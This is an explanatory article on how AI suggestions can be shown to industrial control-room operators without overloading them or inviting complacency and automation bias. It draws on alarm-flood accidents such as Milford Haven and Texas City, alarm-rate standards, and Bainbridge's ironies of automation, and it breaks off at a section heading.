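# Presenting AI suggestions to industrial plant operators without overloading them or making them complacent

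## What operators do and what an AI suggestion adds

Refineries, chemical works, power stations and similar plants run day and night under the supervision of a few people in a control room. These people, the operators, follow the process on screens and step in when something deviates, while automatic controllers make most of the routine adjustments. Software vendors and plant owners are now adding AI to this arrangement. A suggestion is an AI output addressed to an operator that names a fault, a forecast or an action, and that the operator may accept or reject. (Operator always means the person at the desk, never the company that owns the plant.)

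How best to present suggestions is an open practical problem. Too many suggestions, or clumsily presented ones, distract operators from the plant. But if the suggestions are short and usually correct, operators may stop checking them.

### The control room

Operators know the plant mainly through its instruments. Sensors in the pipes and vessels measure temperature, pressure, flow and level. For each important variable, an automatic controller compares the reading with a setpoint, the value the variable should have, and moves a valve until the two agree. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have used to test their methods since the 1990s, is a small example. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses a version with 41 measurements, 11 valves and one stirrer, in which the controllers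 readjust the valves and stirrer every 36 seconds. A real site can have thousands of instruments. Higher-level programs coordinate the controllers so that a correction in one vessel does not upset the next.

A measured value that leaves its normal range can cross two kinds of limit. Crossing the first sets off an alarm, which signals that the operator must respond. Crossing the second causes a trip, in which a protection system automatically shuts equipment down. In Alhazmi's plant the reactor trips at a pressure of 3,000 kPa or a temperature of 175 °C, and the alarm limits are set below those values so that the operator has some time to act. In *Control systems*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, asks that each alarm show the condition, the part of the plant affected, the action required, the priority, the time and the current status. It also asks plants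 not to raise alarms for matters that don't need the operator's attention. Plants often fall short of this, and a serious upset can cause a flood of alarms (commonly more than ten in ten minutes), faster than an operator can deal with them.

Some displays show one section of the plant with its pumps, valves and current readings, while others plot how a variable has changed over the past hours. In *Control room design*, Brazier (2019) emphasizes the overview display, which stays up permanently and lets the operator confirm at a glance that the plant is running as intended. Brazier recommends trend lines for this display because people spot patterns and slow changes much more easily in a curve than in a column of numbers. Four normal-sized screens should be enough for one operator. Operators often ask for more (some wanted as many as 22), but Brazier sees the need for extra screens as a sign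 that the displays scatter information or that the operator has too much to monitor. Any AI suggestion has to fit on screens where space is already in demand.

Operators also have written procedures, on paper or on screen, that set out what to do for each alarm. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, wrote such procedures for a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. The procedure for low pressure in the methanol tank has two steps each for troubleshooting, taking control action and evaluating whether the action worked.

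That tank illustrates what operators do. It holds methanol under nitrogen, which flows in to maintain the pressure as a pump draws methanol out. In one of the simulated faults, the automatic pressure control stops working and nitrogen no longer flows in. The pump keeps drawing methanol, so the pressure falls and the low-pressure alarm goes off. The operator has to switch the nitrogen valve from automatic to manual and set the flow by hand. In another fault, the main nitrogen supply fails. The same alarm goes off, but opening the valve by hand does not restore the supply, so the operator has to switch to a backup, which starts slowly, and turn down the pump in the meantime.

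Brazier sums up the job as detecting deviations early, diagnosing their causes reliably and responding promptly. *A guide to enhancing process safety and plant efficiency*, by Leach, Wright and King, lists much the same competencies and adds gathering and interpreting data. The job gets hard when a disturbance, worn equipment or a failed analyser breaks the assumptions behind the automatic layers. According to *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, by Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), operators must then combine information from alarms, procedures, piping diagrams, interlocks (automatic blocks on actions that could start a hazard) and process trends. From these they must work out how to reach a safe state without tripping the plant.

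Where a safety function depends on an operator's response, HSE assumes that the operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten in a well-designed system. The lowest failure rate it assumes is one in a hundred, for plants that have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. These planning figures don't measure performance in any particular control room, but they show how much room there is for help.

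### Kinds of suggestion

The earliest help an AI can offer is an anomaly warning. A conventional alarm compares one value with one fixed limit. An anomaly detector learns how many variables normally move together and can flag a departure from that pattern even while every value is still within its limits. In September 2026, the company ControlRooms launched a product that it says finds hidden anomalies across thousands of instruments before conventional alarms fire, according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*.

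A diagnosis goes further and names the cause. A forecast gives the plant's future course, and the simplest forecast is a division. Alhazmi takes the distance *m* between a variable and its trip limit, estimates the slope *s* of the variable over the past hour, and computes the time left as

*t* = *m* / *s*

If a reactor's pressure is 200 kPa below its limit and rising by 50 kPa an hour, it will reach the limit in four hours. If the variable is moving away from the limit, or if the slope is no larger than its own standard error, the entry is "stable" instead of a time, so that measurement noise doesn't produce a countdown. Alhazmi feeds these figures to a language model, but an operator could use them just as well.

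Recommended actions and setpoints serve efficiency in normal operation and safety in an upset, when the operator has minutes to judge them. Evonik, a German chemicals company, opened a November 2026 article on AI in its plants with questions about efficiency, such as which temperatures are best, how to run a column, and how to get the optimal product with the least energy. *Decision Making for Process Control Management in Control Rooms* (Amazu, Abbas and colleagues, 2023) lists both anomaly detection and setpoint suggestions among the elements of a modern control room, but reports that real plants used few such systems at the time because people could not see how the systems reached their results.

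Language models can combine all of this in one answer. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a reactor testbed connected to OpenAI's GPT-4o through software that turned raw sensor values into sentences. The model's advice cited readings to two decimals, such as a control rod position of 65.91%, and laid out a procedure: move in steps of 5%, hold for 30 seconds after each, watch certain temperatures and the ratio of power to flow, and pause at 80% for a decision. It also flagged impossible readings, such as negative flows, when the researchers injected them. Such models are used mostly in a company's business networks, according to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), and are not yet common in control rooms.

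### The four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard way to sort these functions. It divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. The machine can do none, some or all of the work in each stage, and its share can differ from one stage to another. The degree of automation is how much of the noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting the machine does in total.

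The table below applies the stages to the methanol tank, with invented wordings.

| Kind of suggestion | What the operator might read | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly warning | Nitrogen flow unusually low for this pumping rate | Information analysis, with some acquisition, since it draws the eye to a reading |
| Diagnosis | Tank pressure controller has probably failed | Information analysis |
| Forecast | Low-pressure trip in about 12 minutes | Information analysis |
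| Recommended action | Switch nitrogen valve to manual and open to 40% | Decision and action selection |
| Language-model answer | Several sentences with any of the above | Any of the first three |

None of the rows reaches action implementation, because the operator still acts or at least consents. Some developers want to go further. Alhazmi notes that earlier language-model tools for diagnosing faults in the Tennessee Eastman process only gave advice. Alhazmi's own system can change setpoints and switch on control loops. A program first checks each proposal against fixed limits and, for those two kinds of action, against a six-hour simulation. Vyas and colleagues also use a separate validator to check the language model's proposals before they are carried out. Vendors appear to be moving in the same direction, judging by Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition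 to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). An output that a program approves and carries out is no longer a suggestion, because no operator accepts or rejects it.

### What the designer can choose

The same diagnosis can reach the operator as a single line or a page of reasoning, before the alarm or ten minutes after it. The display's designer has to decide at least the following.

- Whether to show the suggestion at all. A system can hold back those in which it has little confidence, or those that would not change what the operator does next.
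- When to show it: ahead of any alarm, together with the alarm, on request, or only after the operator has formed a view.
- Where to put it. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues placed their suggestion box on the right-hand of three screens, which also held the alarms and procedures. The detailed pictures of the plant sections opened on the left-hand one, so an operator who wanted to compare the advice with the equipment had to look across the desk.
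- How many to show at once. One best guess is quick to read. A ranked list of three reminds the operator that other causes exist.
- How much detail to give. This is a large part of transparency, the extent to which the display shows what the automation is doing, why, and with what confidence.
- How to express confidence: as a percentage, as a word such as "probable", or not at all.
- What the operator must do to accept. The system might act unless the operator objects, wait for one click, or leave the operator to carry out the action by hand. It might also include a forcing step, an interface step that makes the operator think before accepting, for example by entering a diagnosis first.

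The last choice directly affects the degree of automation. Two systems can display the same words about the nitrogen valve, but one that opens the valve after thirty seconds without a response automates far more of the work than one that waits for the operator.

### Workload, awareness and over-reliance

Workload is the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person has available. The same alarm list can therefore be light work for a rested operator on a quiet shift and too much for that operator during a start-up. Situation awareness is knowing the plant's current state, what it means and where it is heading. In the tank example, an operator with situation awareness knows that the pressure is low, that it is low because no nitrogen is coming in, and that it will keep falling as long as the pump runs.

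The next two terms are easy to confuse, and researchers have not always distinguished them. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its actual reliability warrants, whether or not anything goes wrong. Suppose an AI has monitored the tanks for months and rarely missed anything. One morning the operator is busy with another unit's startup and checks the tank trends only once in three hours, although the AI's record of missed faults warrants a check every half hour.

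Some researchers would object to the last sentence. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, report that definitions of complacency commonly require three things: a person monitoring an automated system, monitoring below some normative rate, and a failure of performance as a result. They consider it circular to define complacency partly by its supposed consequence, and mention the alternative of comparing a person's monitoring with an optimal rate. That seems the better definition, but somebody must work out the optimal rate, which is rarely obvious for a real plant. Merritt and colleagues also describe complacency as a shift of attention towards the tasks a person does by hand. When the automation is very reliable, such a shift can be rational.

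Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Suppose the low-pressure alarm goes off and the AI names a failed pressure controller as the cause. The operator switches the valve to manual and opens it without checking the nitrogen supply gauge, which reads zero. The operator is fully engaged with the tank but has used the AI's diagnosis in place of their own.

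Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong suggestion, such as opening the valve on a wrong diagnosis. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when the AI fails to flag the falling pressure and the operator assumes that all is well. Complacency can also lead to omission errors, which is one reason it is hard to distinguish from automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats the two as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. The distinction still matters in practice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which some people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information needed to refute it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Getting an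 operator to open the right display more often would address complacency but not this problem.

### Four outcomes of advice

A suggestion is either right or wrong, and the operator either follows it or rejects it.

| | Operator follows | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion is right | The plant gets the benefit | The benefit is lost, and the fault may grow |
| Suggestion is wrong | Commission error | The operator has caught the mistake, at some cost in time |

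All four occur in practice. The clearest numbers come from medicine. Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe drugs on a simulated system whose alerts were sometimes wrong. With correct alerts, students overrode the warning and prescribed the dangerous drug in 8.3% of cases. With false alerts, they left out a safe drug in 64.3% of cases, compared with 7.4% without any alerts. The instructions had told them that alerts could be wrong and asked them to check every alert against a drug reference one click away. The exact percentages do not carry over to control rooms, because the participants were students and the task was prescribing drugs, not running a plant.

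The table shows why agreement with the AI is a poor measure of success. An operator who accepts every suggestion scores perfectly on agreement but makes a commission error whenever a suggestion is wrong. However, the table covers only cases where the AI makes a suggestion. When the AI misses a fault, the operator has to notice it unaided. In Lyell's experiment, students missed the dangerous prescription in 49.1% of cases when they worked without alerts, and in 77.8% when the alert system was running but failed to flag it.

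### How researchers measure these things

Studies of operators often use four instruments. The NASA-TLX (Task Load Index) measures workload by asking people, after a task, to rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and their own performance. SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, measures how aware people feel they were. It combines their ratings of understanding (*U*), the demands of the situation (*D*) and the attention they had to spare (*S*) into the score *U* − (*D* − *S*). SPAM, the Situation Present Assessment Method, measures awareness by asking people questions while the simulation runs and the displays stay visible. SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, measures what people know from memory. The experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens, asks about the plant and compares the answers with its actual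 state.

In the formaldehyde simulator Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues asked each participant three SPAM questions, usually in the 6th, 8th and 12th minute of a scenario. The questions were which of two alarms to verify first, why the alarm had gone off, and what would change after the operator's action. For participants with AI support, the first two questions also asked what the suggestion was about and whether it was clear what to do and why. A person can answer those well by repeating what is on the screen. NASA-TLX and SART rely on self-assessment, and people who have overlooked a fault do not know that they have overlooked it. None of these measures directly records whether an operator checked a suggestion before accepting it. To find that out, researchers have to track eye movements, log which displays people open, or insert a wrong suggestion and see who notices.

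### Less effort and less checking

An AI suggestion spares the operator some of the searching and weighing of evidence that a diagnosis takes. But that work is also how an operator finds out that a suggestion is wrong or missing. A NASA lecture on automation failures makes the general point that more automation brings larger gains while it works and larger trouble when it fails. It therefore matters whether a change that makes suggestions easier to take in also makes operators less likely to catch the bad ones.

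## What plant records and accident inquiries show

Operators have worked with alarms, one kind of machine advice, for decades. An alarm carries less information than an AI suggestion because it leaves the diagnosis to the operator. But both draw on the operator's attention, and control systems record the time of each alarm. These logs and the inquiries into the worst accidents show what happened when operators received too many messages, or only a few that were wrong.

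### Milford Haven, 1994

On Sunday 24 July 1994 a thunderstorm passed over the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in south-west Wales. Lightning started a fire in the crude distillation unit, and short power losses upset the units around it. The staff shut down most of the plant but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Downstream of the cracker, a control valve at the outlet of a distillation column had stuck shut. Liquid kept flowing in but could not leave at the bottom, so the pressure rose until the relief valves opened and sent liquid towards the flare, which is meant to burn gas. The liquid overfilled the drum that should have caught it, a corroded pipe at the drum's outlet broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped. The resulting cloud exploded at 13:23, about five hours after the storm, and injured 26 people, none seriously.

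In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The control system had 2,040 alarms in all. According to the Human Factors 101 online guide *Alarm management*, most of them appeared as high priority, although many were only informational. Nothing set the safety-critical alarms apart, and the operators missed information that could have prevented the explosion.

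The operators also had a false picture of the plant. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* records that the control system showed the valve as open when it was shut, and that the screens gave no overview of the process. The company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and the staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Milford Haven has rightly become the standard example of an alarm flood, but fewer alarms would not have corrected the valve display. They would have given the operators time to doubt it, for instance by asking why a column with an open outlet kept filling.

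HSE's inquiry recommended that operators be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest, that plants limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor, and that the ultimate safety of the plant not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. The last recommendation implies that operators will miss some alarms even in a good system.

Other plants besides Milford Haven had problems with their alarms. *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1997), a survey of plants for HSE, found significant shortcomings in the alarm systems of a number of them. In September 1998, explosions at a gas plant at Longford in Australia killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. Operators there received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident. *Alarm handling*, a briefing from the oil and gas industry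 group HPOG, reports that the operators routinely ignored alarms.

### Texas City, 2005

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. It also began with a column that filled because liquid flowed in but not out. This time, however, the operator had too little information, and some of it was false. The account below follows the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

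The column was 170 feet tall, but its level transmitter measured only a five-foot span near the bottom and could not read levels above about nine feet. Two alarms were meant to warn of overfilling, one set at 72% of the transmitter's range and a separate backup at about 78%. The night shift filled the column past both levels. The first alarm went off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on for the rest of the startup. Nobody noticed that the backup never sounded, because neither the procedures nor the training materials gave the level at which it should.

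The day operator resumed the startup at 9:51 with the outlet valve closed, partly because of a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full. Over the next three hours the tower filled, but the transmitter reading fell.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Height this implied | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 13:04 | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

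The operator believed the falling reading because a tower's level normally drops as the tower heats up. The backup alarm had not sounded, which seemed to confirm the reading. Outside staff could not check the level by eye because dark residue had made the sight glass unreadable years before. When the pressure rose at 12:41, the crew attributed it to overheating, which had happened in earlier startups, and vented the tower. The explosion came about 16 minutes after the last reading in the table.

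Comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out would have exposed the error. At 10:10 the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering and 4,100 leaving at the bottom. The outflow reading was also wrong (the true flow was probably zero), but even these readings meant that about 660 more barrels an hour were entering than leaving. The control system showed the two readings on different screens and did not calculate the difference, and BP had not trained its operators to calculate it. The Board found the same weakness in the screens at Milford Haven. After that accident, HSE had recommended in 1997 that displays include a process overview and, where appropriate, a summary of what goes in and what comes out.

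The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that neither phone calls nor a safety meeting in the control room was likely to have distracted the operator. Texas City looks more like an omission error, and it would be unfair to call it complacency, because the operator had a plausible explanation for the reading and no working instrument to test it against.

An AI adviser could have made this better or worse, depending on its inputs. A time-to-limit forecast like Alhazmi's would have reported the level as "stable" because the faulty transmitter showed it falling, giving the operator one more false reassurance. A program that compared the two flows might have detected the error hours before the explosion. Both outputs could have looked equally authoritative to the operator.

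Accident inquiries describe real, high-stakes events in great detail, but they are weak evidence about cause. The Board lists many other conditions at Texas City. The operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was running three process units alone. BP had estimated that these units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even in steady operation. It had also halved the training budget between 1998 and 2004. Nobody can repeat the day with a better screen and the same tired operator, so it is hard to tell which of these conditions mattered most.

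Inquiries also start from disasters, so they provide little information about the days when the same conditions did no harm. The Texas City inquiry is a partial exception, because the Board reviewed the computer records of the 19 startups since April 2000, including the fatal one. In 15 of them, the tower's level had risen beyond the transmitter's range. The high-level alarm had gone off 65 times and stayed on for more than 50 hours in total. BP had investigated none of the earlier 18 startups as abnormal. Its program for recording breaches of operating limits had no upper limit for this tower's level, so the near misses were in the data, but nobody had logged them as such.

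### How many alarms are too many

After the British survey, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a body of industrial companies, published guidance with target alarm rates in 1999. The fourth and current edition of this guidance, publication 191, is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, set similar targets. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the chemical engineers' professional body, compares the targets. Its main figures for one operator's console are:

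| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in steady running | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Alarms that stay on for a long time, such as a day | under 5 (ISA) or under 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |
| Share of all alarms that come from the ten most frequent | under 1% | more than 5% |

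The same guide recommends that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. At Milford Haven, this order was roughly reversed. The flood target is less strict than it looks, because it allows alarm floods for 1% of the time, or about seven hours a month.

The first target assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act, and see the value start returning to normal before being ready for the next alarm. The targets have weaker support than their wide use might suggest. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, they come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees, though the magazine calls them a reasonable starting point.

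Some independent evidence supports the limit for upsets. Researchers from the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group led by the control system vendor Honeywell, filmed operators handling upsets in realistic training simulators and estimated that each alarm took 49 seconds on average to deal with. Earlier work on mental workload suggested that people should be busy for at most 80% of the time available. Dividing 49 by 0.8 gives about 61 seconds per alarm, or roughly ten alarms in ten minutes. At 49 seconds each, the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have taken one person about three hours and 45 minutes.

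*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reports alarm rates at 37 consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants run by the consortium's member companies, mostly in North America. The average was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes and the median 1.77. About a third of the consoles met the target of less than one. An earlier HSE survey had found an average of about five, but companies in the later study tended to submit data from their better consoles, so the lower average doesn't show an improvement over time. On the other hand, the monthly averages included upsets as well as steady running, which pushed them up.

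Results for the busiest periods were much worse. Every console had at least one ten-minute period with more than ten alarms, and only two never went above 20. At 24 of the 37 consoles, at least one period had more than 100 alarms, a level at which EEMUA expects operators to abandon the alarm system. Reising and Montgomery did not record which periods followed an upset, so the two best consoles may just have had a quiet month. The data are also more than twenty years old, but they show that a plant could have an acceptable average alarm rate and still overwhelm its operators at the worst moment. Averaging AI suggestions over a shift would hide the same problem.

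Alarm rates don't show whether the alarms deserved attention. Longford's 300 to 400 alarms a day average between two and three every ten minutes, or fewer per person if several operators shared them. That is above target but close to the average for the consortium's consoles, and at most of those, operators presumably didn't routinely ignore alarms. This comparison excludes the 8,500 alarms in one incident. *Case study of alarms rates in two pipeline companies* found a discrepancy between the standards and operators' actual workloads, and called for further review of both the rates and the definition of an alarm. Comparing a plant's alarm rate with a benchmark can show that the plant probably has a problem, but not that operators attend to the alarms they receive.

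### Reducing alarms

The established remedy is called rationalisation. A team that includes operators reviews each alarm, asks what the operator should do when it goes off, and removes it if the answer is nothing. The team then sets a priority for each remaining alarm and records the reasons. This takes a lot of work at a large plant, so many sites begin with the "bad actors", the few alarms that repeatedly go off without need. The cause is often trivial. For example, a value hovering at its limit can trigger the same alarm dozens of times an hour. Engineers can stop this with a short delay, or with a deadband, which keeps the alarm from clearing until the value has moved back by some margin.

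Grouping combines the alarms that follow a single failure. If a pump trips, the flow drops, then the pressure, then perhaps the level in the next vessel, and each has its own alarm. A grouped display can put these alarms under one heading for the pump. Suppression by plant state removes alarms that are irrelevant in the current mode of operation, such as a low-flow alarm for a pump that the operator has deliberately stopped. Operators can also shelve an alarm, which hides it for a limited time.

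Reising and Montgomery collected stories from four anonymous sites that had used such methods. They call the evidence anecdotal, and a vendor of alarm software has an interest in good results, but some of the figures are large.

Site B cut its average alarm rate by nearly 40% by removing or repairing its most troublesome alarms, many of which duplicated others or reported unimportant status changes. Site C had been rationalising its alarms for ten years and still had high rates. It then introduced software and regular work routines to find bad-actor alarms, and the average rate fell by about 75% in six months, though major upsets still caused alarm floods. Site D's rate fell to about 6% of its original level in the third year of its program. Site A compared its newer, rationalised units with older units of the same type. The older units had up to seven times as many alarms, even though a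 newer unit had tripped completely during the period. The newer units also differed in age and equipment, so rationalisation alone doesn't explain the gap.

Projections are easier to find than results. In a student dissertation, Snelgar studied a coal-fired power station that had never managed its alarms, traced the worst ones over six months, and identified changes that could cut the alarm rate by 40%.

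The consortium's data also show why it is risky to infer cause from plant records. Across the 37 consoles, those where more of the alarms had been rationalised had lower alarm rates, as expected. But consoles whose average rate the company checked more often had higher rates. The authors conclude that monitoring achieves little unless somebody acts on it, but companies may instead be monitoring troublesome consoles more closely. The statistical model explained only about half of the variation.

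Site D provides the best evidence in these records that a plant can lower the load on operators without giving up coverage. Its first round of rationalisation cut the average alarm rate by a third while the number of configured alarms rose by nearly 20%, so operators received fewer alarms from a system that monitored more conditions. The reduction came from alarms that had been repeating or going off without cause, so operators lost little when they stopped.

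The four sites counted alarms, so their results don't show that operators caught more faults, or even as many. An alarm count can fall because engineers removed noise or because they removed a warning that an operator would eventually have needed. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) addresses this concern. Meeting EEMUA's targets can mean cutting alarms to a tenth, and according to the Institute, an energy industry body, companies struggle to do this and still keep operators aware of the state of the plant. Even an alarm that requires no action may have helped an experienced operator notice that a unit was drifting.

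Texas City shows how the judgement could go wrong. If a team had reviewed the tower's high-level alarm in 2004, the records would have shown that it went off in startup after startup and stayed on for hours, without any harm following. Operators would have explained that they overfilled the tower on purpose, to keep the furnace from running dry. Suppressing the alarm during startups would have looked sensible. But it would have hidden the only alarm that worked on the day of the accident, although by then operators had learned to disregard it. The better response would have been to examine the process rather than the alarm, and ask why the plant could not start up within its limits.

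In 2018 a blowout and fire at a gas well in Oklahoma killed five workers. The safety consultancy exida reports that American investigators found that contributing factors included the lack of alarm rationalisation and of alarms adapted to the state of the operation. Consultancies earn money from alarm rationalisation projects, but this finding came from the investigators.

Much of this practice also applies to AI suggestions. A designer can remove a suggestion that calls for no action, combine three that have the same cause, or hold back advice on a pump that is out of service. Reviewing suggestions is harder than reviewing alarms, because an alarm has a fixed limit that a team can examine once, while a learned model may produce a message that no team has seen before. A plant would have to review types of suggestions and samples of past output instead of every possible message.

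### AI suggestions in working plants

Companies have begun to describe AI suggestions in their own plants, and Evonik gives one of the fuller accounts. Its subsidiary Evonik Oxeno built COMPAS, a system it uses at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. The team first ran more than a million simulations of the process, using physical models checked against operating data. It then trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. During normal operation, COMPAS reads current process data and recommends an efficient way to run the process. Operators see the recommendation on a dashboard and make the final decision.

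One application is the production of 1-butene, a raw material that the plant has to separate from a mixture of very similar molecules. The separation takes a lot of energy, and plants usually purify the product somewhat more than necessary so that it never falls below specification. COMPAS searches for the point where the product just meets specification. Evonik reports that in the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8%. The team expects savings of 9% to 18% in the long term.

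These are Evonik's own figures, published in its own magazine, and the company has an interest in showing that the project succeeded. They are believable as measures of efficiency, which plants meter closely. But steam use could have fallen either because operators examined each recommendation and rejected the poor ones, or because they accepted everything and were lucky that the model was good. The percentages can't be used to tell which happened, because they depend on both the quality of the advice and the quality of the checking.

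Wrong advice is also less dangerous here than during an upset. If COMPAS recommends too little steam, the product will probably fall below specification, which laboratory analysis should reveal whether or not the operator questioned the recommendation. During an upset, the operator has only minutes, and there may be no second check on a wrong diagnosis. Good results with setpoints are therefore weak evidence of how operators would treat fault advice, and months of good setpoints might even make them readier to trust it. As the system reduces the old margin, the same error in its advice will also do more damage.

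In their 2026 product launches, ControlRooms and Honeywell promise more than efficiency. ControlRooms promises early warning of anomalies, and Honeywell promises autonomous control rooms. Both companies are selling these systems, and their launches describe what the systems are for, so the launches are poor evidence of how operators behave after using the systems for a year.

Interviews and surveys can establish whether operators read the suggestions, find them distracting, or understand where they come from. Amazu, Abbas and colleagues reported that a lack of this understanding has held back the use of such systems. Self-reports are much less useful for studying over-reliance, because operators cannot report errors they never noticed and may not want to disclose the ones they did notice in a survey run by their employer.

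Plant logs could be more useful if they recorded each suggestion, the operator's response and what the fault later turned out to be. Even then, they would cover only the faults that somebody eventually identified. To judge a vendor's claim of early detection, a plant would also need to know how many of the early warnings were false and how many faults reached an alarm limit without any warning from the AI.

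## Why fewer and simpler suggestions can help or harm

Operators stop listening to a system that sends hundreds of messages. Less obviously, they might also miss faults when a system sends a few short messages and is usually right. The classic explanation for this second problem comes from process control and is more than forty years old.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest. The operator usually has two jobs left, watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that the automation itself makes both jobs harder.

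Taking over requires skill and knowledge of the plant, and both fade without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an unpractised one makes it swing back and forth around the target. The operator also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching has to act without that picture, just when something unusual has gone wrong.

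Watching is no easier. Vigilance experiments had shown by 1950 that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Operators will not monitor it well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Asking them to log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

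Bainbridge's point about checking applies most directly to AI. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check them. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear how the operator should judge the result. Operators face this problem when they use an anomaly detector that compares hundreds of variables.

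Having the computer give advice and leaving the decision to the operator avoids some of these problems. But Bainbridge expected operators who followed advice to react more slowly, and in a less coordinated way, than those who worked out the steps themselves, and to get no practice in thinking. In a study by Ephrath that Bainbridge cites, performance was worse with computer help, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Advice may therefore save operators work only if they check less of it, and then they will catch fewer mistakes.

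Bainbridge also speculated that operators might learn little about a process from a display so clear that they never have to think. Research on memory had suggested that people remember information better when they have had to work out its meaning. Bainbridge accepted, however, that such displays always help people react quickly.

The paper is five pages long and reports no experiment of its own, and several of the studies it draws on involved pilots. It also includes an anecdote that doesn't fit the image of the passive operator, about an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

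### Where attention goes

According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In their account, a neglected manual task soon goes wrong, while an automated task usually carries on without trouble. Most checks of a reliable system find nothing, so checking seems a waste of time. Operators gradually shift their attention to the manual tasks, where it makes a visible difference, and are looking elsewhere when the automation fails.

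The same logic applies to automation bias once a suggestion is on the screen. Looking up the nitrogen supply takes effort, and on most days it would only confirm what the AI displayed.

Some of the evidence fits this account well. In an experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe, people with several tasks were most complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable. When they had only the automated task to monitor, its reliability made no difference. Other researchers tried to prevent complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, but this failed, so putting suggestions in a better place may not solve the problem.

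Other results fit the attention account less well. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. Eye tracking showed that they spread their attention about equally, and their detection of failures hardly changed with reliability. If attention closely followed reliability, they would have neglected the most reliable display. However, a single laboratory session may be too short for people to learn which display needs less attention. Plant operators have years to learn this, so the result is only weak evidence against the attention account in a plant.

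Operators' beliefs about the system's reliability matter in any case. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment in which people managed a simulated warehouse with an aid that was always 75% reliable. The experimenters told some participants that it was 60% reliable, others 75% and others 90%. The first two groups underestimated the aid's reliability, and the third estimated it more accurately. People often expect automation to be perfect, so an error can lower their opinion of it more than it should.

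It is less clear how a heavy workload changes reliance on automation. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which people relied on it more under time pressure. Bainbridge quotes an older observation by Sinaiko that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Both seem plausible in a control room, where an operator under pressure may accept the AI's first diagnosis, or may ignore the AI and fall back on familiar routines.

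### When less checking is rational

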